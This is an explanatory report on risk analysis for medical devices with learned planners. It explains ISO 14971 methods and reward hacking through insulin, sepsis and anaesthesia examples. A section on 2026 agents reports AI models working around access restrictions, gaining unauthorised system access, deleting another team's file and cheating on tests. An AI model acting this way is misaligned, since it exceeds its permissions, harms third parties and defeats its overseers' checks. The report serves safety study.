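# Hazard analysis for medical devices whose planners invent their own solutions

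## What are medical device risk analysis and learned planning?

Medical device risk analysis identifies how a device could hurt someone and estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. Manufacturers do it before a device goes on sale and revise it as reports come back from users. In artificial intelligence, a planner is software that chooses a sequence of actions to reach a goal, instead of following a fixed sequence. A learned planner makes some or all of those choices using a model trained on data or by trial and error.

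ISO 14971 is the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, and its current edition is ISO's *Medical devices* (2019). It applies to every phase of a device's life and to software that is itself a medical device. Jos van Vroonhoven, who convened the working group responsible for the standard, traces the structured techniques behind it to the decades after the Second World War in *Risk management for medical devices and the new ISO 14971*. The growth of aviation and aerospace, along with worries about nuclear plants, created a need for them.

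### From hazard to harm

ISO 14971 defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as excessive force, heat or a wrong dose. A hazard can be present in a device for years without hurting anyone, because a sequence of events must first produce a hazardous situation. A hazardous situation is any circumstance that exposes people, property or the environment to the hazard. Even then, harm may not follow, since a patient can receive too much of a drug without being injured.

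Risk is the combination of a harm's probability and its severity. A risk control is a measure that removes a risk or keeps it within a stated limit. For every hazard, the manufacturer must look for the reasonably foreseeable sequences of events that lead to a hazardous situation, and then estimate the risk of each.

Analysts often estimate the probability of harm as P = P1 × P2, where P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation arises and P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm. ISO's companion guidance, which India adopted unaltered as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices* (2023), illustrates this with a frayed wire under the cover of an electrical device. The same calculation applies to an infusion pump, the bedside machine that delivers a drug to a patient at a controlled rate.

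One hazard of such a pump is free flow, in which gravity drains the drug into the patient and the motor no longer controls the rate. The 2014 guidance *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle*, from the FDA, the US regulator, lists causes of free flow, including a broken valve in the drug line and a pump placed much higher than the infusion site. It gives no probabilities, so the figures below are invented for illustration.

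| Event | Probability per infusion |
|---|---|
| A valve in the drug line breaks | 0.0001 |
| The pump stands well above the patient | 0.5 |
| Nobody has closed the hand clamp on the line | 0.2 |
| All three together (P1) | 0.00001 |

The hazard is the excess dose, and the hazardous situation is a patient connected to a freely flowing line. Suppose that one such patient in ten suffers a serious injury (P2 = 0.1) and one in a hundred dies (P2 = 0.01). The hospital should then expect ten hazardous situations and one serious injury per million infusions, and one death per ten million. The split also shows which probability a risk control would reduce. A second valve lowers P1, while a smaller drug bag lowers only P2, because less drug can run in before the bag is empty.

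Multiplying the probabilities of the three events gives P1 only if the events are independent. If nurses leave clamps open and hang pumps too high mainly on hurried shifts, the true P1 is larger than the product.

Practitioners disagree about how useful the split is. Van Vroonhoven calls it helpful but not mandatory. In *Probability of Occurrence* (Bills and O'Leary, 2023), an exchange on a forum for regulatory specialists, Dan O'Leary called it "pedagogical and not practical". Under the guidance, an analyst who can estimate only one of the two probabilities can set the other to 1 and check whether the resulting risk is still tolerable. If the analyst cannot estimate the probability of harm at all, the decision must be based on severity alone. Software failure is first on the guidance's list of cases where probabilities are hard to estimate.

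Risk analysis includes software because software faults are systematic. They are design errors that stay hidden until a particular combination of inputs occurs, then appear every time it does, whereas a valve wears out gradually. In *A preliminary hazard analysis for the GIP number entry software*, Masci found 53 potential errors of this kind in the part of a pump's software that reads the keypad. In one, the pump ignores the decimal point because the field accepts only whole numbers, so a nurse who types 100.1 gets 1001 with no warning. How often that happens depends on how often nurses type a decimal point into that field, which no bench test of the pump can measure.

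Masci also points out that "hazard" is ambiguous. Suppose a pump drops keystrokes, the nurse therefore programs it wrongly, and the patient receives an overdose and is hurt. Almost any event in that story could count as a potential source of harm. Masci calls the overdose the hazard and everything earlier a cause. The choice matters because two analysts who apply the word to different events will produce lists that look different for the same pump.

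### FMEA, fault tree analysis and HAZOP

The chain gives analysts a structure, and manufacturers use a handful of established techniques to fill it in. The FDA names the three below among the methods it expects pump makers to consider.

In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), the analyst takes one component at a time, lists each way it can fail, and traces the consequences through the device to the patient. The results go in a table. For the pump, one row might record that the line valve breaks open, the drug flows by gravity, and the patient receives an overdose. Variants of the method apply the same analysis to manufacturing steps or user actions. The analyst needs to know the device's construction in some detail before starting, and generally considers one fault at a time, which makes redundant parts and combinations of faults hard to handle. The analyst also assumes that problems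 begin with a failure, so the table has no row for a component that meets its specification.

Most FMEA tables end in a score, the risk priority number, which analysts use to decide what to fix first. Analysts rate each failure from 1 to 10 for severity, for frequency, and for how hard it is to detect in time, then multiply the three ratings to get a score between 1 and 1,000. *Introducing a change in hospital policy using FMEA methodology* reports how a hospital team did this for its potassium chloride solutions. One problem was that only three concentrations were available. The team rated this 9 for frequency, 5 for severity and 9 for detection, and the resulting score of 405 was above its cut-off of 300. The staff's attachment to familiar doses was rated 9, 4 and 1, for a score of 36. The two problems had the same frequency rating and similar severity ratings, so the difference in their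 scores comes almost entirely from detection.

Scores for infusion pumps can look more exact than they are. In a study of continuous drug infusions by Apkon and colleagues, which *Use of Failure Mode and Effect Analysis Methods* summarises in a review of children's hospitals, "programming the pump" scored 269 against a limit of 150. Since 269 is a prime number, it can't be the product of three whole scores from 1 to 10, and is presumably an average of several people's ratings. A failure that is lethal (10), almost impossible to detect (10) and very rare (1) scores only 100, which is below the limit. The score also differs from risk as ISO defines it, which has no separate term for detection. In the Bureau of Indian Standards text, detectability counts only to the extent that detecting a fault allows somebody to prevent the harm.

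Fault tree analysis works in the opposite direction. The analyst starts from an unwanted outcome, called the top event, and traces its causes back to single components or the lowest level at which a control could act. The result is a branching diagram whose joints are logical operators. In the pump example, free flow is the top event, and an AND joint connects it to the broken valve, the high pump and the open clamp. An OR joint might add a second route, such as a crack that vents the line and lets gravity drive the flow. An AND joint multiplies probabilities, and an OR joint roughly adds them when the events are rare, so if the crack has a probability of 0.000002, the total for free flow rises from 0.00001 to 0.000012. A fault tree can show combinations of causes, including human errors alongside broken parts. But someone must already have identified the top event, and the guidance describes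 the method as primarily a way to analyse hazards that other techniques have identified. The method also depends on the analyst being able to break the device's behaviour down into a finite set of events that lead to the top event.

A hazard and operability study, or HAZOP, starts from the design intent, a description of what the device is supposed to do. A team of people who know the device and its clinical use goes through the description piece by piece, applying guide words such as NO, MORE THAN, LESS THAN, AS WELL AS and PART OF. If the intent is "deliver 5 millilitres of drug an hour", NO could mean a blocked line, MORE THAN an overdose, and AS WELL AS might mean air mixed in with the drug. The team records each deviation with its possible causes and consequences. The method came from the chemical industry and can be used before anyone has chosen the components. It is based on the assumption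 that harm comes from deviations in design or operation. If the pump delivers exactly what the intent describes and that hurts the patient, the guide words won't help the team find the hazard unless somebody questions the intent itself.

Analysts seldom rely on a single technique, and the guidance warns that some techniques do not identify hazardous situations. A newer method, STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis), starts instead with the commands a controller can issue and the contexts in which each would be unsafe.

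### The parts of a planner

An ordinary pump runs at the rate a nurse sets. More elaborate devices follow a protocol, a list of rules that a designer wrote in advance. For a pump that gives a sedative, one rule might be to raise the rate by 1 millilitre an hour if the patient's sedation score stays above 60 for five minutes. Even if the protocol is poor, a reviewer can read every rule to see how the device will behave and ask a clinician whether the rule is sensible.

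A planner replaces the rules with four parts, which a hypothetical anaesthesia pump can illustrate. The pump has one channel for a sedative and another for a muscle relaxant. Electrodes on the patient's forehead produce a score from 0 to 100, and a lower score indicates deeper sedation.

The objective is the score or goal by which the planner ranks possible actions. Here the designers want the sedation score near 50 over the next hour, with as little sedative as possible. They might write that as a cost to minimise, adding up over twelve five-minute steps:

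cost = sum of [(predicted score − 50)² + w × sedative given]

The weight w sets how much deviation from 50 the designers will accept to use less of the drug. The planner ranks plans by their total, with the lowest first. Anything the designers left out of the formula, such as the patient's comfort or the amount of relaxant, does not affect the ranking.

The model of the world predicts what each action will do. Given the patient's current state and a pair of drug rates, it returns the likely score five minutes later. Pharmacologists can write the model by hand from equations for how the body absorbs and clears a drug, or developers can train it on records of past operations.

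The set of possible actions is everything the software may command. If each of two channels has eleven rate settings, the planner chooses from 121 pairs of rates at every step.

The software must then choose among them, either by search or with a trained policy. In search, it tries candidate sequences on the model, compares their costs and carries out the first step of the one with the lowest cost. Five minutes later it measures again and repeats the process. Twelve steps with 121 choices each make about 10²⁵ possible plans, so practical programs examine only a small, promising fraction. A trained policy is a function that takes in the patient's state and returns an action. Developers train it beforehand, often over millions of rounds on a simulated patient, strengthening whatever lowers the cost. At the bedside the policy does not search, and its code may not contain the objective, even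 though the objective shaped it during training.

A program that searches over a hand-written model is a planner, and its plans can surprise its designers. Learning adds another difficulty, because nobody wrote down the regularities that the model or policy has picked up from its data. SIST's *Medical devices* (2026), the Slovenian standards institute's issue of the final draft of ISO's machine learning guidance, defines machine learning by this contrast with strictly following specific instructions. The draft also describes learned planners, though not by that name. These devices generate several treatment options, select the best one with a trained model and carry it out, with little or no direct action by a user.

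Where a protocol's design documents list its behaviour, a planner's give the risk analyst a goal, a means of prediction and a range of permitted commands. The planner's behaviour appears only when the software is used on a patient.

### Three causes of harm

The anaesthesia pump could hurt someone in three quite different ways.

A part can fail. For example, the valve on the sedative channel can stick open and give the patient too much sedative. The stuck valve would do the same harm whether a planner or a nurse controlled the device.

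A model can misinterpret its input. For example, an electric scalpel sends noise into the forehead electrodes, the model treats the noise as a sign of waking, and the software raises the dose for a patient who is already deeply sedated. The electrodes, processor and pump all work to specification, but the model's inference is wrong. Better training data or a noise filter might prevent the error.

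A plan can also meet its objective and still hurt someone. Suppose the sedation score partly reflects muscle activity in the forehead, so muscle relaxant lowers it, and the objective penalizes the use of sedative but not relaxant. The plan with the lowest penalty may be to give a great deal of relaxant and very little sedative. The score settles at 50, as the model predicted, but the patient is awake and cannot move. Preventing this requires a different objective or a narrower set of actions. Replacing parts would not help, and a more accurate model might only make the plan work more reliably. An unanticipated solution is a plan that meets the stated objective in a way the designers did not foresee. Many such solutions are harmless and some are improvements, which is a large part of the reason for building planners.

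Car safety engineers have made similar distinctions. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) compares two standards. ISO 26262 confines hazards to malfunctioning behaviour and, in their reading, rests on the implicit assumption that a system is safe if it perfectly carries out its design intent. ISO 21448 adds harm from technical limits, such as a sensor with too short a range, and from incomplete specifications. These categories match the three causes closely but not exactly, because a specification can be incomplete in ways unrelated to planning, whereas a planner actively searches the options the specification leaves open.

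Real incidents do not always fit a single category. Koopman and Widen describe a robotaxi that struck a pedestrian whom another vehicle had thrown into its path. It stopped, lost track of the person, and then pulled over with the pedestrian underneath. Losing track of the pedestrian was a misjudged input, but pulling over is normally what a designer would want after a crash, and here it caused further injury. San Francisco's fire department reported 74 cases of robotaxis getting in the way of emergency crews. In some incidents of this kind, a car immobilises itself to avoid a crash but puts somebody else in danger by doing so. Nobody definitively tied an injury to those cases, and engineers may have programmed the stop as a fallback, so they are better examples of a goal defined too narrowly than of an invented plan.

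Can a manufacturer find and control harm from a plan that nobody has yet imagined, using techniques that start from failed parts, known bad outcomes and deviations from intent? If not, what must supplement or replace those techniques before anyone connects a patient to the device?

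## How does a planner reach a harmful solution that nobody foresaw?

A planner reaches a harmful plan the same way it reaches good ones, by picking the candidate with the best score. If some candidates score higher than their value to the patient justifies, they tend to rank at the top.

Machine learning researchers call this reward hacking. A reward is a number that training increases, just as the planner in the anaesthesia pump reduces its cost. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as passing a task's checks while violating its intent. It is therefore an unanticipated solution that the designers would have rejected if they had thought of it.

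### How the score and the intent come apart

Sometimes the objective leaves out something that matters, as the anaesthesia pump's cost formula leaves out muscle relaxant. Even careful designers can make this mistake, because people write objectives with normal treatment in mind, and in normal treatment nobody gives a large dose of relaxant with hardly any sedative.

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) deliberately built omissions like this in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*. In their simulated epidemic, a learned policy set the level of social distancing, and its objective covered public health and the economy but not politics. The larger of two models tightened restrictions earlier, while intensive care use was still low. This kept both infections and average restrictions down, but a government would have had trouble defending rules against an outbreak that the public couldn't yet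 see. Giving an item too little weight in the objective has much the same effect as leaving it out.

A second problem is that designers often can't measure what they care about, so they score a stand-in. The sedation score stands in for unconsciousness. A planner scored on a patient's temperature could do well by giving a drug that lowers the fever without treating the infection. Pan and colleagues found a clear example in a traffic simulator, where average speed stood in for short journeys. Small models merged their car onto the highway, which slowed the other cars slightly, while larger models stopped it on the ramp. Average speed rose because the highway traffic no longer had to make room, even though the people on the ramp were stuck.

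Simulators give planners another way to reach a harmful solution, because every virtual patient differs from a real one in some way. In a video game that Pan and colleagues adapted, the objective rewarded keeping a plane alive with as little shooting as possible. Some agents exploited a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the game ran on. In a drug simulator, a programmer might set a minimum blood pressure to stop the software from crashing. Once a virtual patient reaches that minimum, a larger overdose brings no further penalty, and training can produce a policy that relies on this.

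A plan of that kind would not meet its objective on a real patient, because the real pressure would keep falling. An ordinary modelling error can have the same result, but it arises by chance, whereas training reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including behaviour that exploits a mistake in the simulator.

Finally, a plan can have side effects on things that have nothing to do with the task. A surgical robot scored on reaching its target quickly loses no points for dragging a drip line that lies in the way. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a safety test in which an AI agent had to free up space in a shared store and deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. The pump's designers could fix their omission by adding a term for relaxant to the objective, but side effects are harder to fix this way because the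 objective would need a term for everything in the room.

### Why more search makes a rare flaw likely

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the plans a planner might consider exploits a flaw, and that these plans always score higher than sound ones. A program that picked one plan at random would carry out a flawed plan once in every 1,000 decisions. A program that draws n candidates and carries out the best one will use a flawed plan whenever the n candidates include at least one. If p is the share of flawed plans, a single candidate is sound with probability 1 − p, and all n are sound with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. So:

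probability of choosing a flawed plan = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 0.001, the formula gives these results:

| Candidates compared | Probability that the chosen plan is flawed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% |
| 10,000 | more than 99.9% |

Flawed plans are equally rare in every row. Only the amount of searching changes.

This makes it hard to estimate P1, the probability that a hazardous situation arises. A valve that breaks once in 10,000 infusions does so regardless of the software's goal, so an analyst can use a rate measured on a bench. Sampling plans at random in the same way would give a rate of 0.001, which is too low by a factor of about 630 for a planner that compares 1,000 candidates. A batch of 100 randomly chosen test plans would contain no flawed plan about nine times in ten. If the manufacturer fitted a faster processor that let the planner compare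 1,000 candidates instead of 10, P1 would rise from 1% to 63%, but a table of component failures would show no increase in risk.

The formula assumes that the candidates are independent draws with the same chance of being flawed. Real search programs violate this assumption, so the formula's figure can be too high or too low. Many of their candidates are near copies of each other, and 1,000 plans that are really 100 plans repeated ten times give 9.5%, not 63%. But many programs also concentrate on the most promising region as they search, and if flawed plans score well, that region contains more of them and the formula's figure is too low. If only one in ten flawed plans outscores every sound plan, the figure for 1,000 candidates also falls to 9.5%. Nobody knows p for a real device, so the calculation is useful for showing how risk grows with search, but its result shouldn't go into a risk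 file.

A trained policy is selected before sale, and every unit carries the same one. The 63% is therefore closer to the chance that the whole product line has the flaw than to the share of patients affected. If it does, every patient who reaches the relevant state gets the harmful plan. ISO's companion guidance lets an analyst set an unknown P1 to 1, which may be less pessimistic than it sounds for this kind of flaw.

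Experiments broadly support this. Pan and colleagues define optimisation power as the effective range of policies that a system can search, and varied it by changing model size, length of training, precision of the actions and quality of the observations. They tested nine flawed objectives in four simulators. In five cases, optimising the flawed objective lowered performance on the real goal, and in four of those five the drop came suddenly as models grew, as it did with the car on the ramp. A manufacturer who tested a small model and extrapolated from it would have missed the drop. The other four flawed objectives did not lower performance on the real goal, so a gap between score and intent is not enough by itself to cause harm.

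### Insulin dosing on simulated patients

The most direct medical experiments use an extended version of an FDA-approved simulator of type 1 diabetes. The virtual patient eats meals and wears a noisy glucose sensor. Every five minutes, the policy receives the last four hours of readings and doses and sets the next dose of insulin.

The version by Pan and colleagues is weaker evidence of harm than it first appears. Their objective was a measure of medical risk, based on how likely the patient was to suffer a dangerous drop in blood sugar. The "real" goal was the patient's expected bill for insulin and emergency visits. Larger models reduced the simulated patients' medical risk more than smaller ones did, but they also used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, avoiding one visit pays for about 4,200 units, and the larger models'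 extra insulin cost more than it saved. A higher bill is not harm under ISO 14971, so a risk analyst would have had little to record.

In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) reversed the roles, so that the real goal was the patient's health and the objective prioritized saving money on insulin. For comparison, they trained a baseline policy to imitate a conventional insulin controller. The scores below measure health in thousands, and scores closer to zero are better. Each trained policy's score is the median of five training runs.

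| Policy | Health score |
|---|---|
| Baseline that imitates a conventional controller | −72.6 |
| Trained on the cost-saving objective alone | −599.0 |
| Same objective, with a penalty for departing from the baseline | −47.6 |
| Trained directly on health | −43.4 |

Training on the flawed objective alone gave a score about eight times worse than the baseline's. Laidlaw and colleagues show how this can happen with a policy that tends to give only slightly less insulin than the baseline at each step, yet over time leaves the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. Someone who checked each dose separately would see little wrong, so a safety envelope (a set of limits the device must stay within whatever plan it chooses) would have to cover the glucose level as well as the dose.

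We can't estimate from these numbers how often this would happen, because Laidlaw and colleagues chose their training settings partly to ensure that reward hacking would occur, so that they could test ways of preventing it. The result shows how bad the outcome can be when training fully exploits a wrong objective.

Their definition of reward hacking is useful to a device maker because the comparison is with existing practice. An objective counts as a reasonable stand-in if it correlates with the real goal in the situations that the existing policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the stand-in does worse on the real goal than the existing policy did. Laidlaw and colleagues then prove a lower bound on how much the real goal must improve:

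real gain ≥ (1/r) × [gain on the stand-in − √((1 − r²) × D)]

Here r is the correlation under the existing policy, and D measures how far the new policy has moved from the situations and actions that the existing one produces. Both gains are in standard deviations. Suppose a stand-in has a correlation of 0.8 and a new policy improves it by 2. If D is 4, the square root is 1.2, and the real goal must improve by at least 1. If D is 25, the square root is 3 and the bound is −1.25, so the patient could be worse off even though the score went up. The bound holds only if the new policy also avoids every situation that the existing one never reaches. Evidence from past treatment therefore gives weaker support for a planner the further its plans depart from that treatment, and people usually want a planner because of those departures.

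The penalty in the third row of the table uses this idea. It is based on the situations the patient reaches and the doses given in them. A more common penalty, which compares only the choice of dose at each moment, did not beat the baseline in the glucose task. The strength of the penalty also mattered. A setting twenty times weaker than the best one gave −164.0, and one five times stronger gave −113.3, both worse than the baseline. Laidlaw and colleagues could identify the best setting because they had the real health score, which a developer with only the stand-in would lack.

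### Sepsis treatment learned from hospital records

Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection. Doctors treat the falling blood pressure it causes with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow the blood vessels, but they disagree about how much of each to give. In *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician Learns Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care*, Komorowski and colleagues (2018) trained a policy on the records of past patients. Every four hours, it recommended one of 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses, with five levels of each. Its reward depended on whether the patient survived. In a separate set of records, mortality was lowest among patients whose doctors had given the doses the policy recommended.

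Survival is a sound objective, but the patient records used in place of a simulator can mislead the planner. Doctors give the most vasopressor to the patients closest to death, so high doses and deaths go together in the data whether or not the drug causes the deaths. Where the records fail to capture how ill patients were, a policy that withholds treatment from people who need it can appear to improve survival.

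The published criticism concentrated on evaluation. In *Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (2018), Gottesman and colleagues warned that the way researchers summarise a patient's history, the variance of their estimates and confounding in simpler comparisons can all make a treatment policy look better than it is. The comparison of matching doses is open to this problem because a rule that never gave vasopressors would agree with doctors mainly about the mildest cases, and those patients mostly survive anyway. In *Does the "Artificial Intelligence Clinician" Learn Optimal Treatment Strategies for Sepsis in Intensive Care?* (2019), Jeter and colleagues examined the treatment the AI Clinician suggested for individual patients instead of relying on averages.

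Later researchers changed the rewards and the methods but did not solve the problem. Yu and Huang (2023), in *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, wrote that the field still faced "a severe evaluation challenge". Their remedy included a reward that combined the main factors in mortality with indicators from treatment guidelines. A broader reward leaves out less, but each added indicator is another proxy that a policy could improve without helping any patient.

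*Development of a Reinforcement Learning Algorithm to Optimize Corticosteroid Therapy* (2023) reports a steroid policy that was associated with lower mortality than the clinicians' own policy in Amsterdam hospital records. It calls for validation elsewhere before any bedside trial. *A Reinforcement Learning Model for Optimal Treatment Strategies in Intensive Care* (2024) does not claim that its policies would outperform clinicians in practice, and presents them for doctors to scrutinise.

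By 2026 the assessment had become blunter. The review *Artificial Intelligence to Facilitate SEP-1 Measure Compliance and Fluid Management in Sepsis* notes that these methods assume there is no unmeasured confounding, "which is rarely true". It recommends treating most of their output as hypotheses, leaving the decision to a clinician, and evaluating the tools prospectively, with safety measures, before anyone uses them to guide resuscitation. The sepsis research therefore gives good reason to distrust a learned policy's estimate of its own value, but it does not include a case in which an invented plan hurt a patient.

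### What general-purpose agents did in 2026

Much of the recent evidence of unwanted solutions comes from outside medicine, from language model agents that run software and use websites. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which the company's Claude models worked around data access restrictions or submitted a sensitive form on a real website when they should not have. Some of the sites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

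More serious cases appear to be much rarer. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four in which Claude gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but someone had misconfigured the tests and it was connected to the open internet. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no other case as severe. Most of those transcripts showed no sign of internet access and so offered little opportunity for the same thing to happen, which means that four in 481 million can't be treated as a failure rate. The circumstances are still relevant to device makers, because a planner that has only been used on simulated patients will act in the same way when the patient is real.

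The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety testing company Gray Swan launched in December 2026, measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages the results over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen. Faisal gives a rate of 62.8% for another Google model, Gemini 3.8 Flash. This wide range suggests that developers can do a lot to reduce cheating. It also means a device maker can't assume one model's rate applies to another.

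How the experimenter describes success also matters. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When told that any work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of agents cheated in the first round, before they had any teammates' work to copy. 94% of the agents that then saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. A manufacturer whose devices learn from pooled records would need to consider whether one device's exploit could spread to the rest in a similar way.

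All of these counts depend on detecting the cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses a language model to review what agents did during its evaluations, and treats the resulting rates as lower bounds because the model may miss cases. Efroni partly avoids this problem by planting exploits in the tasks so that a program can detect when an agent uses one, but this only works for exploits that somebody thought to plant.

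Working software that is given a task and a check will sometimes satisfy the check in a way its developers did not want, and this applies to medical devices too. These percentages do not, however. A pump's planner sets a few drug rates and has no websites to explore, so it has far fewer ways to reach an unexpected solution.

### Is plain error the bigger problem?

A sceptical safety engineer could accept all this and still object that most harm from learned systems comes from ordinary errors. A sensor picks up noise, the training data omits children, or a patient has a disease the model wasn't trained on. If invented solutions cause only a small share of the harm, a manufacturer with a limited budget should spend it on better data and more testing.

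The evidence above gives that view some support. Researchers deliberately wrote the flawed objectives in the glucose and traffic simulators, and the sepsis critiques mostly concern biased estimates, a familiar statistical problem. User reports also support it. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, has gathered 3,607 public complaints about AI agents. Its classifier labelled 6.0% of them reward hacking, 43.4% overeagerness (presumably doing more than the user asked) and 17.2% destructive actions.

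Those shares aren't enough to answer the question, though. The complaints are unverified, a language model assigned the labels, and one complaint can have several. The site collects reports of misbehaviour, so it would seldom include a system that simply gave a wrong answer. Adding those errors would make the share of reward hacking even smaller. But some of the overeager and destructive actions may be side effects of pursuing a narrow goal, and those should count as unanticipated solutions.

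Bad objectives could justify separate treatment even if they cause only a small share of harmful solutions, because better predictions reduce plain error without correcting the objective. The link between better planners and greater danger is less certain than the simulator experiments suggest. Pan and colleagues often found that more capable systems did worse on the real goal, yet GPT-6.2 Astra, among the strongest models available in late 2026, had the lowest cheating rate that Gray Swan measured. Developers' training choices evidently matter as well as capability.

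Records could do much to explain how a particular device reached a harmful solution. The planner could log the score it predicted for each plan, and the hospital could record the actual score and what happened to the patient. If the two scores matched and the patient was still harmed, the fault was in the objective. The awake patient in the anaesthesia example would be such a case.

If the prediction was wrong, the model was at fault, either by chance or because the planner favored plans whose results the model overestimated. An engineer could test this by running the chosen plans and a random sample of rejected ones on a second, independently built simulator. Chance errors should affect both groups about equally. If the predictions are too optimistic mainly for the chosen plans, the planner has been selecting its own model's mistakes. Investigators could use an adverse event report, such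 as the one about insulin dosing in the FDA's MAUDE database, to separate these causes only if it included the planner's predictions along with the injury.

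## Which medical devices already plan, and how freely?

Patients already depend on planners in insulin pumps, radiotherapy software and a few surgical robots. How much such a device can surprise its designers depends mainly on the range of plans it can make and on whether its model is hand-written or learned. A surprising plan matters more to the patient if nobody checks it before the device carries it out.

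### Planners in routine use

An automated insulin delivery system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump. Every few minutes the controller reads the sensor, predicts where the patient's glucose is heading and resets the pump. In most commercial systems, engineers wrote the prediction model by hand, and the software adjusts a few settings to suit each patient. The plan is a short series of insulin rates, each between zero and a maximum. A clinician sets up the controller, but nobody approves the individual doses, many of which the pump gives while the patient is asleep. *Autonomous Decision-making in Medical Devices* (Agler, 2026), a talk by an FDA official, puts automatic insulin delivery on a spectrum of autonomy alongside closed-loop anaesthesia and self-adjusting ventilators.

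Radiotherapy planning software has far more options. A doctor outlines the tumour and the organs to protect, and sets dose goals for each. The software then searches for the beam shapes and intensities that best meet the goals, often adjusting thousands of numbers at once. Some products add a model, trained on earlier patients' plans, that predicts how low a dose each organ could receive. A doctor and a medical physicist review the result before the first treatment.

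Those reviewers have long dealt with mild unanticipated solutions. If the goals cover only the tumour and the outlined organs, the software can meet them by sending extra radiation through tissue that nobody outlined. Hospital staff therefore add goals for the surrounding tissue. They can also see an unwanted hot spot on the dose map and reject the plan.

*Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots* (Lee, Baker and colleagues, 2024) describes three kinds of surgical robot that also produce a plan for the individual patient. The TSolution One plans how to shape the bone for a knee or hip replacement, then mills it while the surgeon watches. The Mona Lisa proposes where to take samples from a prostate and moves a needle guide into place. The ARTAS iX harvests hair follicles for transplant and works out the best angle for each one. In all three cases, a surgeon reviews the plan and decides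 whether the robot should carry it out.

It is less clear whether any of these three is a learned planner. The FDA's records don't list any of them as using machine learning, but the ARTAS iX's manufacturer advertises machine learning that "learns new patterns". Lee and colleagues found the same mismatch for two other robots but did not investigate why. A risk analyst working from public documents can't tell whether the advertised learning affects the plan or only helps the camera recognise hair.

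Most surgical robots for soft tissue do not plan. The surgeon controls every movement of the da Vinci, the best-known of them, from a console. Some newer products automate a small part of the work. The Maestro system, one of Agler's examples, uses machine learning only to recognise surgical instruments, and its software moves only the camera, to keep a chosen instrument in the centre of the picture.

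### Levels of autonomy

Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017), in *Medical robotics*, proposed six levels of autonomy because medical robots had no equivalent of the scale used for cars. The right-hand column shows how many FDA-cleared surgical robots Lee and colleagues placed at each level.

| Level | What the robot does | Cleared robots |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no autonomy | Follows the user's commands | Not used |
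| 1, robot assistance | Guides or steadies a person who stays in continuous control | 42 |
| 2, task autonomy | Carries out a specific task that a person starts | 4 |
| 3, conditional autonomy | Generates strategies, and a person selects or approves one | 3 |
| 4, high autonomy | Makes medical decisions under a doctor's supervision | 0 |
| 5, full autonomy | Performs a whole operation without a person | 0 |

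Lee and colleagues screened 37,981 records to find these 49 robots, all with an FDA clearance between 2015 and 2023. Their scale starts at Level 1, so the 42 robots at that level include remote-controlled ones such as the da Vinci, which Yang and colleagues would put at Level 0. Only 19 of the 49 had accompanying clinical test data, including all three at Level 3. The count has not risen much since. RAPS's *FDA robotic medical device workshop focuses on safety and promise*, from December 2026, gives a total of more than 50 authorised robotic systems.

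The levels are only approximate. A January 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence in Minimally Invasive and Robotic Gastrointestinal Surgery*, puts most commercial systems at Level 0. *Surgery 4.0*, from August 2026, counts bone milling as Level 4 because the robot removes the bone itself, while Lee and colleagues give a bone-milling robot Level 3 because the surgeon approves the plan. According to *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation*, the technical report IEC/TR 60601-4-1 treats generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option as separate functions instead of assigning a single number.

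A bigger problem for hazard analysis is that the levels measure how much the person does, so a device can rank high even if its actions are fixed in advance. *Surgery 4.0* also puts laser eye surgery at Level 4, yet after the surgeon sets the parameters, the laser runs a programmed sequence and has almost no room to invent anything. Radiotherapy software can search an enormous range of plans, but it would rank lower because a doctor must approve the result.

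A surgeon's approval also protects the patient less if the robot can change the plan afterwards. The review *Autonomy in Surgical Robotics* describes a Level 3 robot as one that can plan a task and update the plan during execution. The surgeon would then have approved only the initial plan, which may differ from the one the robot carries out.

### Experiments on soft tissue

Bone keeps its shape while a robot cuts it, so a plan made before the operation stays valid. Soft tissue stretches and moves, and a CMU Robotics Institute seminar notice lists its unpredictable changes of shape among the fundamental problems of automating soft-tissue surgery. Researchers have therefore had to build robots that replan during the operation.

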